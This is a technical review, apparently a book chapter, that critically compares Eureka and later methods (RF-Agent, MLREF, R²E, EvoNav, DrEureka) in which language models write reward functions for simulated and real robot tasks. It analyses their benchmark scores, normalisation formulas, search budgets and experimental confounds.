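
A second exchange, for a robot hand that turns a cube to a series of target orientations, shows how a faulty term can survive. The first program had one term, which rewarded the cube for being close to its target orientation. That term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for most of training, while the number of targets reached in a row climbed from about 1 to 9. By the second rule, a flat term means that learning has stalled. Here it was flat because the simulator sets a new target whenever the hand reaches the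 old one. GPT-4 rightly kept the term, and added a penalty for spinning the cube too fast:

```python
penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5)) if spin > 5 else 0
total_reward = rotation_reward - penalty
```

GPT-4 described this as a penalty for large angular velocities, but the minus sign in the exponent makes it shrink as the cube spins faster. It is 0.90 at a spin of 5.01, 0.37 at 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at 6, so a hand that spins the cube very fast is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and Eureka selects programs by score alone. The next reflection might not expose the mistake either, because the penalty would also be near zero if the hand had learned to turn the cube slowly.

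### What the search needs

Eureka can try hundreds of programs because Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Gym, is fast. The simulator runs the physics and trains the neural network on the same graphics card, without passing data through the computer's main processor. *Isaac Gym* (2021), the paper that introduced it, reports that this makes training 100 to 1,000 times faster than the usual arrangement, which runs the physics on the main processor and only the network on the graphics card.

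Each search took Ma and colleagues less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards, so the five searches for a task took less than five days. If training were 100 times slower, a search that now takes a day would take more than three months. Simple tasks need less computing power. For the Meta-World tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a search usually included 40 short training runs and took about five hours on average on eight virtual processor cores.

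Later papers often give Eureka a smaller budget when they use it as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gives a Eureka-style system four programs, in two rounds of two, to match the amount of training used by the competing method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes the programs and also chooses between them, in place of a fixed rule. The test is fair at that budget, but a weak result would not show how a search over 400 programs performs.

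Eureka also needs someone to have written the task score. For all 29 tasks, Ma and colleagues used scores that came with the benchmarks. Some are simple. For balancing a pole, F is how long the pole stays up, and for opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the drawer has moved more than 0.39 metres. Writing even a simple score takes some knowledge of the task, and the score may leave part of the task out. When the task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, an attempt is a success under F if the spout comes within 5 centimetres of the bucket, whether or not any water goes in.

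When the task description and the score, F, disagree, Eureka's search follows the score. For a task called DoorOpenInward, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the benchmark's description, which says that an open door should be closed. But F counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 metres apart, which apparently means that the door is open. A program that rewarded closing the door would therefore score zero and lose to one that rewarded opening it. In this case the score corrects a mistake in the description. Eureka has no similar check on F itself, because it uses F to pick the winner of each batch, write the feedback and choose the final program.

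## Eureka: results on 29 tasks and on pen spinning

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones on 29 simulated tasks from two public benchmarks. They also used Eureka to train a simulated robot hand to spin a pen, a task they set up themselves.

### The test

Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym. In the simplest, a cart balances a pole, and the policy takes four numbers as input and outputs one motor command. In the largest, a five-fingered robot hand called the Shadow Hand turns a cube to a target orientation, and the policy has 211 inputs and 20 outputs. In others, an ant and a humanoid run, a quadcopter hovers, and an arm opens a cabinet.

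The other 20 tasks come from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark and use a pair of Shadow Hands to do things such as throw an object from one hand to the other, open a bottle or stack two blocks.

Both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends, so that data probably contains little of their code. However, the tasks of making ants and humanoids run are much older, and the data may well include rewards that people wrote for them in other simulators.

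The main baseline was the human-written reward that came with each task. A second baseline, called Sparse, used the task score F itself as the reward. F indicates success or failure on the two-handed tasks, but on several Isaac Gym tasks it is a running measure such as forward speed, so the name "Sparse" is not strictly accurate there. The third baseline was the rebuilt version of Language to Rewards.

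Ma and colleagues used the same PPO program for every reward, with the benchmark's settings for each task. They trained five new policies on each final reward, measured F at ten evenly spaced points in each training run, kept the highest value from each run, and averaged the five results. Keeping the highest value favours rewards whose policies fluctuate in performance, because a brief peak counts in full. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka's average training curve was less smooth than that of the human-written rewards, so this rule may have helped Eureka a little.

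### The human-normalised score

F is a speed for one task and a share of successes for another, so the raw numbers can't go into one average. Ma and colleagues therefore rescaled them:

score = (F_method − F_sparse) / |F_human − F_sparse|

A reward that does as well as training on F (Sparse) scores 0, and one that matches the human-written reward normally scores 1. The absolute value matters only when the human-written reward does worse than Sparse. In that case, it ensures that a higher F still gives a higher score, but the human-written reward scores −1.

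In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list raw results from their own runs of Eureka on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reward programs, and the search could try up to 80 per task. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

| Task | Sparse | Human-written | Eureka | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: run | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
| Humanoid: run | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
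| Anymal (four-legged robot): follow a set velocity | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter: hover at a point | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Allegro Hand: turn an object | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| Shadow Hand: turn an object | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |
| Franka arm: open a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |

For the ant, (5.77 − 0.14) / (6.75 − 0.14) = 0.85, so Eureka's reward achieved 85 per cent of the human-written reward's improvement over Sparse.

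The seven scores average 2.00, which overstates Eureka's advantage over the experts' rewards, mostly because of the cabinet task. The human-written reward opened the cabinet in only 11 per cent of attempts and Sparse in 4 per cent. The formula divides by the difference, 0.07, so any reward that works moderately well gets a very high score. The average without the cabinet is 1.19, and the median of all seven scores is 1.04.

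### The headline figures

Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent.

The 83 per cent in the abstract corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks. In the results section, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is also 24 tasks. The figure in the abstract therefore appears to include ties as well as wins. The human-written reward did better on the other five two-handed tasks.

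The 52 per cent is an average over all 29 tasks, and a few extreme scores could have dominated it. Ma and colleagues limited this by clipping each score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging. One of their generated rewards for the cabinet task scored 11.98, which was counted as 3. Without clipping, it would have raised the average by another 31 percentage points. The upper limit therefore makes the average more cautious, but the lower limit can inflate it, because a reward that does worse than Sparse counts as 0 no matter how much worse it is.

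Even after clipping, the average doesn't describe a typical task. Both headline figures would also result if eight tasks scored the maximum of 3, sixteen tied exactly and five scored about 0.8. The real scores were surely more mixed, but an average improvement of 52 per cent doesn't mean that Eureka's robots usually did about 50 per cent better.

Success rates on the two-handed tasks are easier to interpret. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows the same testing procedure, reports an average of 55.3 per cent for Eureka, about nine percentage points above the 45.9 per cent for the human-written rewards. Language to Rewards averages 24.4 per cent and Sparse averages 10.4 per cent.

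In the same comparison, Eureka has a normalised average of 2.66 on the Isaac Gym tasks, and Language to Rewards has 1.69. Taken at face value, this means that even Language to Rewards, which uses a fixed sum of template terms, beats the experts by 69 per cent on these tasks. That is hard to reconcile with its poor results on the harder tasks, but a few easy wins over weak human-written rewards would explain the high average. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) omits all nine Isaac Gym tasks because they have relatively few state variables and Eureka already writes good rewards for them.

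Ma and colleagues also ran one test outside Isaac Gym, on a humanoid in the MuJoCo simulator, changing only a formatting tip in the prompt. The humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 when trained with Eureka's reward and 5.92 when trained with the official human-written reward.

### Advantages on each side

Eureka chose its reward for each task from up to 400 programs, using the same score F that was later used in the comparison. The human-written rewards went through no such selection in this test. Training five new policies removes the luck of a single good run, but Eureka still benefits from having searched for a high F.

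This selection is a legitimate way to solve the reward design problem, which is to find the reward that leads to the highest F. But it matters for the claim about human experts, because the people who wrote the benchmark rewards may have cared about things that F leaves out, and they had no chance in the test to try hundreds of variants and keep the best.

F can leave out qualities that people value in how the humanoid runs. Ma and colleagues ran a version of Eureka in which a person replaced the automatic summary, describing each result in everyday language and asking for a safer and more stable way of running. They then showed 20 people side-by-side videos of the resulting runner and Eureka's highest-scoring runner. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, although it was slower and so had a lower F.

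The human-written rewards had an advantage too, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the PPO settings for them. Booth and colleagues found that changing such settings can completely change how rewards rank, so this tuning could have put Eureka at a serious disadvantage. It is hard to tell which side had the larger advantage.

Ma and colleagues also applied nearly the same search to human-written rewards. They chose several two-handed tasks, including some where Eureka had done well against the experts and some where it had not. For each task, they started from the human-written reward instead of GPT-4's first proposal and let Eureka revise it as usual. On every task, the result beat both the original human-written reward and the reward Eureka had written from scratch.

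The task with the kettle and the bucket shows how much room for improvement there could be. The human-written reward begins with two terms, for moving the right hand to the kettle's handle and the left hand to the bucket's. It pays for bringing the spout to the bucket only while both hands are close, which means that the distances from a hand's five fingertips to its handle add up to less than 0.7 metres. In simplified form:

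```python
spout = 0
if right_hand_dist < 0.7 and left_hand_dist < 0.7:
    spout = 0.5 - 2 * distance(bucket_handle, kettle_spout)
reward = 1 + spout - right_hand_dist - left_hand_dist
```

In the training log, the right hand's average soon settled at about 0.4. The left hand's average stayed between 0.69 and 1.02 for the rest of training, so the spout term seldom applied and its average stayed close to zero. The policy almost never succeeded. One round of revision by GPT-4 raised the success rate from 11 per cent with the human-written reward to 91 per cent.

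Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at picking the relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward. The kettle reward fits that description, since it tracks the right objects but has a condition that the left hand rarely meets. It would fit equally well with the simpler explanation that nobody had spent much time tuning it. In either case, part of Eureka's lead is due to how little search had gone into the baseline.

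For the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues computed 95 per cent confidence intervals from 100 training runs, five for each of the 20 final rewards, and found that Eureka's rewards had a statistically significant lead over the human-written ones. Because the five runs for each task use the same reward, they measure how much training varies but not how much the quality of the reward varies from one Eureka search to the next. The main results use the best of five searches, so someone who runs a single search should expect worse results.

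The runs by Gao and colleagues support this caution. With at most 80 programs per task, Eureka fell short of the human-written reward for the ant and the humanoid, although the gap for the humanoid was smaller than the spread between training runs. They also tested Eureka on ten of the two-handed tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, and 512 programs per task. Its success rate was less than half that of the human-written reward on three tasks, which were putting an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. Gao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and using a small model is a severe test. Still, their results make it unlikely that Eureka matches human experts with every model and budget.

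### What the parts of Eureka contribute

Ma and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to see how much each one mattered.

The first test concerned revision. On average, the rewards from Eureka's first round were worse than the human-written ones, and only later rounds overtook them. This rise is weak evidence that revision helps, because the published curve shows the best reward found so far, which more attempts can't lower. Better evidence is that a single batch of 32 first attempts scored lower than two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks. Ma and colleagues call the evolutionary search "indispensable" on this basis. That word is too strong, because the test stops at 32 programs while a full search uses 80, and the 2026 results with Claude Opus 5 showed no clear advantage for revision at 80.

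Next, they replaced the reward reflection with the task score values alone. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, with larger losses on tasks with many state variables. For this test only, they averaged over the separate searches instead of taking the best one. They argue that an average better shows a change in the language model's behaviour, which is reasonable, since the best of five searches can hide several bad ones. But the headline results use the best search, so removing the reflection would not necessarily lower them by 28.6 per cent.

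The Eureka paper also reports a test that replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and scores fell. The main text reports that Eureka with GPT-3.5 still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks, but the appendix makes a similar claim about the dexterous manipulation tasks instead, so it is unclear which tasks the claim covers. The paper concludes that Eureka also works with weaker models.

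Gao and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the model. Eureka's average score on their seven tasks was 2.00 with GPT-4o and 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini. The cabinet task exaggerates the difference, because Eureka found no useful reward for it with the smaller model. Without it, the averages are about 1.19 and 0.83, so Eureka still scores above the human-written rewards with GPT-4o and below them with GPT-4o-mini. Among the other six tasks, the humanoid's score fell proportionally the most, from 0.84 to 0.10. With GPT-4o-mini, the humanoid ran at 3.29, barely faster than the 3.01 it reached when trained on F directly.

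### Pen spinning

For the benchmark tasks, experts had already written rewards that worked at least some of the time. Ma and colleagues wanted a harder task, so they chose one in which a Shadow Hand must keep a pen rotating in a set pattern for as many cycles as possible.

Eureka adapts its pen-spinning task from Isaac Gym's cube-turning task. It replaces the cube with a pen that was in the simulator's files but not used in any task, and keeps the same physics settings. As with the cube, the simulator sets a new target orientation whenever the hand turns the pen to the current one.

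The researchers used *curriculum learning*, in which the learner practises an easier task before the intended one. In the first stage, Eureka searched for a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and the researchers trained a policy with the best one. In the second stage, they continued training the same policy with the same reward, but the targets now followed a fixed, repeating list of *waypoints*, orientations that together make up one cycle of the trick.

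```python
R = eureka("turn the pen to the target orientation")
policy = train(new_policy(), R, targets=random_orientations)  # pre-training
policy = train(policy, R, targets=repeat(waypoints))          # fine-tuning
```

The final policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. The policy from the first stage alone could not complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the waypoints from the start. The latter probably failed because each waypoint appears only after the hand has reached the previous one. An untrained policy that keeps dropping the pen would therefore keep repeating the first turn and seldom reach the others. Random targets give it experience of many different turns. The same two stages produced several other spinning patterns with other lists of waypoints.

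For this result, GPT-4 wrote the reward for turning a pen to a given orientation. People decided to train in two stages and wrote the list of waypoints, which describes the pen's path through the trick, so the policy only had to discover the finger movements. The curriculum was essential, since both one-stage attempts failed with the same generated reward.

It is less clear whether the generated reward was also essential. Ma and colleagues present pen spinning as a task that manual reward design could not previously solve, but all three training schedules they compare use Eureka's reward. The human-written reward for turning the cube would have been a natural comparison, because the pen task has the same form. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether spinning the pen required a better reward or only a better sequence of targets.

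The result was also confined to simulation. Ma and colleagues say that leaving the physics settings unchanged ensures realism, but Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"* that fast movements learned in simulation may violate real physics and the limits of real hardware. They trained their own system in simulation with a human-written reward, then fine-tuned it on 45 successful attempts by a real four-fingered Allegro Hand. The real hand could then spin pen-like objects continuously. It turned ten such objects at least half a revolution in 47 to 81 per cent of attempts, depending on the object.

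## RF-Agent and later methods: getting more from each training run

A single Eureka search uses up to 80 training runs, but GPT-4 reads the logs of only four of them, one for each program it revises. Each of the other runs takes about as much computing time, and some of their programs may have contained a useful reward term but failed for another reason.

Training also costs far more than the language model. Gao and colleagues put the language model's cost at about 18 US cents for a Eureka search on the ant task and 32 cents for a search with RF-Agent, their own method. On a machine with four graphics cards, an RF-Agent search took nine hours on average for an Isaac Gym task and 40 hours for a two-handed task. Giving the language model much more to read therefore makes sense if it makes each training run more useful.

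### Monte Carlo tree search

RF-Agent borrows its search procedure from programs that play board games such as Go. A game has far too many possible continuations to examine, so the program builds a tree of the more promising ones. The root of the tree is the current position, and each child is a position one move later. The program repeats four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, it moves to the child with the best combination of good results and few visits, and continues until it reaches a position without children.
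2. *Expansion.* It adds one or more children to that position.
3. *Simulation.* It plays the game to the end from there, in the simplest version with random moves.
4. *Back-up.* It uses the result to update the score and visit count of every position on the path back to the root.

A position with few visits gets a bonus because one lost game is weak evidence that the position is bad. The bonus shrinks with each visit, so the program gradually concentrates on the moves that keep doing well.

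### A tree of reward programs

In RF-Agent's tree, each node except the empty root stores a reward program, a short description of the idea behind it, the task score F of the policy trained with it, and the training log of its reward terms. The root's children are the language model's first attempts. Every later node is a revision of its parent.

An expansion adds eight programs to the selected node. The language model writes them from five different prompts:

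- Two programs change the structure of the parent, for example by adding or removing a reward term.
- Two keep the structure and change the weights and other numbers.
- Two combine the parent with parts of high-scoring programs from anywhere in the tree.
- One follows from the parent's own history. The model reads the programs that led to it, with their results, and works out which changes helped.
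- One has to differ in form from the parent and from programs on other branches.

The first four programs use only the parent, while the other four use the rest of the tree. Eureka keeps too little of its search history to make this second kind of revision.

The simulation step takes much more computation than in a board game, because each new program requires a complete training run. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and repairs the program. The model then rewrites the description to match the finished code, since later prompts will include that description.

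With eight training runs per expansion, a budget of 80 runs allows at most ten expansions. RF-Agent therefore has to choose between branches on very little evidence, whereas Go programs can run thousands of simulations before a single move.

### One selection step

For every child of the current node, RF-Agent computes

U = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + σ(v)),

and moves to the child with the highest value. Q is the child's backed-up score and N its visit count. The first part of the formula rescales Q to between 0 and 1. The square root is the bonus for few visits. The last part, σ(v), comes from the language model, which imagines how an expert would perform the task and rates from −1 to 1 how well the program fits. A softmax function σ turns these ratings into positive shares. The factor λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero, so the search explores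 early and later concentrates on high scores.

After an expansion, the back-up rule updates each node on the path:

Q ← 0.3 · Q + 0.7 · (highest Q among its children), N ← sum of its children's N.

Many game-playing programs use the average result here. RF-Agent uses the highest, which suits a search that needs only one good program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three first programs for the ant, A, B and C, reach speeds of 4.0, 3.5 and 1.5. RF-Agent has expanded A once, and the eight new programs scored between 1.0 and 5.0. The back-up gives A a score of 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.7 × 5.0 = 4.7 and a visit count of 8. If the model's ratings are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and Q_min and Q_max are the extremes of the whole tree, then with λ = 0.36 the values are:

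| Program | Q | N | Rescaled Q | Bonus for few visits | σ(v) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.36 |
| B | 3.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.19 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.19 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

RF-Agent selects B and writes eight revisions of it, whereas Eureka would revise the program that scored 5.0. Late in the search, when λ has fallen to 0.08, the same entries would give 1.02 for A and 0.83 for B, so RF-Agent would select A and repeat the comparison among A's children.

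The model's own rating matters little here because it separates A and B by only 0.04. It matters more on hard tasks, where every early program may have a task score near zero, so Q does not help choose between them.

### What RF-Agent gains

Gao and colleagues gave Eureka and RF-Agent the same number of training runs, 80 for each of seven Isaac Gym tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 1.70, compared with 0.63 for Eureka. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00. Much of the difference again comes from the cabinet task. The averages for the other six tasks are closer:

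| Language model | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent scored 0.42 higher than Eureka with the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.14 higher with the stronger GPT-4o. RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini even scored slightly higher than Eureka with GPT-4o.

The advantage was larger on the three two-handed tasks where Eureka, with GPT-4o-mini and 512 runs, fell below half the success rate of the human-written rewards. With the same model and number of runs, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded those rewards. Gao and colleagues invented two tasks for the ant, in case the models had seen reward code for the standard ones. With RF-Agent's rewards, the ant lay on its back in 73 per cent of attempts and ran to a checkpoint and back in 82 per cent, compared with 64 and 52 per cent with Eureka's.

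It is less clear that the tree causes the improvement. RF-Agent has the model describe its idea in a sentence before writing code. When Gao and colleagues removed this step, the ant's speed fell from 6.22 to 4.96, and the Allegro Hand's score fell from 22.52 to 14.64. Eureka scored 4.87 and 13.87 with the same model, so on these two tasks RF-Agent without the written ideas was barely better than Eureka, even though it still used the tree. Asking for an idea first would be easy to add to Eureka, and newer models that reason before they answer may not need to be asked.

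The variety of prompts also helped. With only the prompts for the two kinds of local change, the scores fell to 5.13 and 18.76. Removing only the prompt for a program of a different form lowered the scores by about 2 per cent.

### Keeping individual reward terms

Each time RF-Agent combines programs, the language model has to find their useful terms again. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each reward term separately in a permanent pool, with a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose. A reward program is a weighted sum of terms from the pool. In each round, the model can add a term, delete one, correct a term's code, or replace both its code and its description.

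Xie and colleagues found that a plain sum of terms failed on tasks with several stages. MLREF avoids part of this problem because each term is free-form code that can contain its own conditions.

In each round, MLREF trains with three versions of the pool. It drops any version that scores too far below the best result so far and merges the terms of the others. If none is good enough, it returns to the previous pool and gives the model feedback on what failed, whereas Eureka always builds on the best candidate from the latest round.

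MLREF sets the weights using the language model's judgement and the correlation between each term's value and the task score during training, allowing for a delay. Calculating the correlation takes little compute and uses information that Eureka leaves to the language model to interpret, but correlation is a poor guide to what a term contributes. A penalty for energy use usually grows as a robot learns to run faster, so it correlates negatively with speed and MLREF lowers its weight, even if the penalty prevents wild movements. MLREF also raises the weight of a term that increases as the robot improves, even if the term did nothing to cause the improvement.

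Liu and colleagues used the same 17 tasks as Gao and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model for every method. On the Isaac Gym tasks, they report normalised averages of 3.29 for MLREF, 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka, a lead of 25.2 per cent for MLREF over the best earlier method. Without the cabinet task, Eureka has the highest average, 1.64, ahead of MLREF with 1.56 and RF-Agent with 1.49. On the ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average success rate, 70.8 per cent against Eureka's 66.4, but it was best on only two.

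Liu and colleagues also argue that returning to an earlier pool makes the search more stable, citing the Shadow Hand as an example. The search did progress steadily there, but the final reward was unreliable. The five policies trained with it averaged 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, while Eureka's averaged 17.11 with a standard deviation of 2.17.

### Separate roles for the language model

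Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, keep Eureka's five batches of 16 but change who writes what. The first batch is unrestricted. After that, the same language model works under three different sets of instructions, and each draws on a list of the five best programs found so far:

- The *Explorer* reads the best program and another from the list, and has to depart from both.
- The *Guardian* makes careful changes to the best program, for example by rescaling a term that dominates the others.
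- The *Evolver* combines the best program with another from the list and makes a few small changes.

The second batch contains 12 programs from the Explorer and two each from the Guardian and the Evolver. The Explorer then writes four fewer programs in each batch, and the last batch has eight from each of the other two. This fixed schedule reduces exploration over time, as the shrinking λ does in RF-Agent, but it doesn't need a tree.

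The roles did produce different kinds of programs. For the Allegro Hand, the Explorer's programs averaged 4.9, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. A low average is acceptable for the Explorer if it occasionally finds an idea that the other two can improve. In one search for a reward for lifting a pot with two hands, every program in the first batch scored zero. The Explorer then added a term for upward movement and a bonus for using both hands equally. The Guardian adjusted the scales and weights of the result, which raised the score sharply.

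With Qwen3-Max writing all programs and 80 runs per task, R²E averaged 2.49 on six Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent, 1.85 for REvolve (which evolves a population of programs) and 1.46 for Eureka. About four fifths of R²E's lead over Eureka comes from the cabinet task. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R²E, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.13 for Eureka. R²E also had the highest success rate on each of the eight two-handed tasks tested.

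Chang and colleagues also tested R²E with fewer training runs, and on two tasks it nearly matched Eureka with a quarter to a half as many. It reached a speed of 6.57 on the ant task with 40 runs, compared with Eureka's 6.59 with 80. On the Allegro Hand task, it scored 19.07 with 20 runs, compared with Eureka's 19.24 with 80.

Adding rounds also helped more than enlarging batches. Five rounds of eight runs did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks tested, despite using fewer runs in total. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found weaker support for revision in Eureka with Claude Opus 5.

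Chang and colleagues tested R²E with lists of three to 16 programs on four of the tasks. Lists of five worked best, and they reported those same scores in their main comparison. This gives R²E an advantage unless they tuned the other methods in the same way.

### Testing programs before full training

All these methods still train a full policy with every program. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduce this cost for a robot that has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people. They evaluate eight candidate programs in three stages:

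1. *Recorded movements.* The researchers collected 100 scenes with ten robot trajectories each. At every moment, fixed rules rank the ten trajectories by success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate reward ranks them by the reward they have accumulated. Its score is the average rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means that they agree completely. The language model revises the programs over ten generations, without any training.
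2. *Short training runs.* Each program trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the model revises it using the results. Sixteen rounds require 128 short runs.
3. *Full training runs.* Three more rounds train full policies for 10 million steps each, which makes 24 runs.

The 128 short runs take about 1 million steps in total, a tenth of a single full run. Yet the first two stages account for most of the improvement in success rate. The robot reached its goal in 89.4 per cent of episodes with CrowdNav++, the existing system that supplied the policy network, and its human-written reward. The success rate was 90.1 per cent after the first stage, 92.9 after the second and 93.2 after the third. The last stage reduced collisions from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent, but timeouts rose from 1.4 to 2.3 per cent.

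Eureka's reward reached 86.7 per cent, less than the human-written reward. EvoNav's search took 9.2 hours of graphics card time, compared with 36 for CARD, an earlier method that filters programs by comparing trajectories before training. Zhao and colleagues don't give this figure for Eureka. EvoNav's robot got in people's way more than the robot trained with the human-written reward, scoring 7.7 compared with 4.2 for entering the space where people were about to walk.

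The first stage can miss loopholes in a reward, because a policy that exploits one will usually behave in ways that the recorded trajectories don't contain. A reward can therefore rank all the recorded trajectories correctly and still be easy to exploit. The argument for the second stage also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues argue that short runs predict full ones because the scores in both stages have nearly the same distribution, but two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still rank the programs quite differently.

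### Comparing the four methods

The scores for the first three methods are normalised averages on Isaac Gym tasks, with the average excluding the cabinet in the last column.

| Method | Language model | Tasks | Training runs per task | Seeds for final reward | Eureka → new method | Without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 7 Isaac Gym, 10 two-handed | 80 or 512 | 5 | 0.63 → 1.70 | 0.83 → 1.25 |
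| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 7 Isaac Gym | 80 | 5 | 2.00 → 2.68 | 1.19 → 1.34 |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 Isaac Gym, 10 two-handed | 81 | 5 | 2.14 → 3.29 | 1.64 → 1.56 |
| R²E | Qwen3-Max | 6 Isaac Gym, 8 two-handed | 80 | 5 | 1.46 → 2.49 | 1.13 → 1.36 |
| EvoNav | gpt-oss-120B | Crowd navigation | 128 short, 24 full | Not reported | 86.7% → 93.2% success | n/a |

RF-Agent and R²E had the same number of training runs as Eureka. MLREF's 81 runs were split into three separate searches of 27, and Liu and colleagues kept the reward from the best search. Eureka and RF-Agent each used their 80 runs for a single search. The total budgets are fair, but part of MLREF's result may come from restarting rather than from its pool. A Eureka baseline with three short searches would have shown how much. For EvoNav, it is unclear whether Eureka had a comparable budget.

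As in the original Eureka tests, the five seeds don't show whether a second search would find an equally good reward, and the difference could be large. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate fails and that its system needs several runs to find the best ones. Small differences between methods in the table could therefore be due to luck.

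### Better search or better models

Leaving out the cabinet task, RF-Agent led Eureka by 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with Qwen3-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it trailed Eureka by 0.15. This is only a rough trend because tasks and training settings differ between papers, but it fits the idea that a capable model needs less help from the search.

The cabinet is an exception, because the newer methods opened it far more often than Eureka did in all of these comparisons. With Qwen3-Max, for instance, the success rates were 100 per cent for R²E, 82 per cent for RF-Agent and 38 per cent for Eureka. The normalised average gives this task too much weight, but the improvement looks real.

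Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of language model matters. When they replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o in MLREF and changed nothing else, results on three tasks fell to an average of 41 per cent of their original level. The success rate for opening a bottle dropped from 98.7 to 4.1 per cent. When they removed the pool instead, results on the three tasks fell to an average of 73 per cent of their original level.

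Comparing scores across papers would exaggerate how much the models have improved. Eureka's ant ran at 5.77 with GPT-4o in Gao and colleagues' test and at 12.35 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Liu and colleagues' test. But Liu and colleagues trained their final policies for 20,000 epochs, while Gao and colleagues used the benchmark's default length. Liu and colleagues also took their baseline scores for human-written rewards from Gao and colleagues' runs, so their normalised scores can't show how far the generated rewards outperform the human-written ones.

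In all four methods, a fixed procedure decides which program to revise, what the language model gets to read and when to train. Gao and colleagues call the model an agent, but it makes none of these choices. A general coding agent could read the simulator's files, start training runs and decide which results to examine. The Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation* gives GPT-6 Astra a little of this freedom by letting it choose between programs. None of the four papers compares its search with a coding agent that has the same number of training runs, so they don't show whether a dedicated search still has an advantage.

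## DrEureka: generated rewards on a real quadruped and a real hand

Eureka picks the reward whose policy scores highest in simulation, and that policy may work only there. A simulated robot can overload its motors without damaging them, and the simulator's friction, masses and motor strengths never quite match the real ones. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka to deal with both problems. They tested the result on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and a LEAP Hand, a low-cost hand with three fingers and a thumb.

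Engineers often handle the mismatch in physics with *domain randomisation*. They vary friction, mass and other values in simulation, so that the policy learns to cope with all of them. Someone has to decide which values to vary and how widely. If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy may fail to learn the task at all. DrEureka has GPT-4 choose the ranges as well as write the reward. The aim is to find a reward R and a distribution 𝒯 of physics values that maximise

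F_M*(A(M, 𝒯, R)),

which is the reward design problem with F measured in the real world, M*, instead of in the simulator, M. DrEureka's search has no access to that score.

### The three stages

1. *Reward search.* GPT-4 writes reward programs in a normal Eureka search, except that the task description also asks for safe movement. The search returns its best reward and the policy trained with it.
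2. *Physics test.* The researchers run this policy in simulation with one physics value changed at a time. For each value, they record the lowest and highest settings at which the policy still meets a fixed success criterion. This needs no further training.
3. *Domain randomisation.* GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which values to randomise and sets a range for each. It does this 16 times independently, and the researchers train policies with each of the 16 configurations, always using the reward from the first stage.

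Friction shows how a value passes through the stages. For the running task, the physics test tried friction settings from 0 to 10. The policy passed at both ends, so GPT-4 received the full range as its limits. (The policy could pass at zero probably because the simulator combines this setting with the friction of the floor.) In the configuration that Ma and colleagues print, GPT-4 narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 5.0, and explained that this would cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. That is still wide compared with the range in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), which follows an existing training setup for another four-legged robot and varies friction only between 0.6 and 1.4.

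For several other values, the physics test did most of the narrowing:

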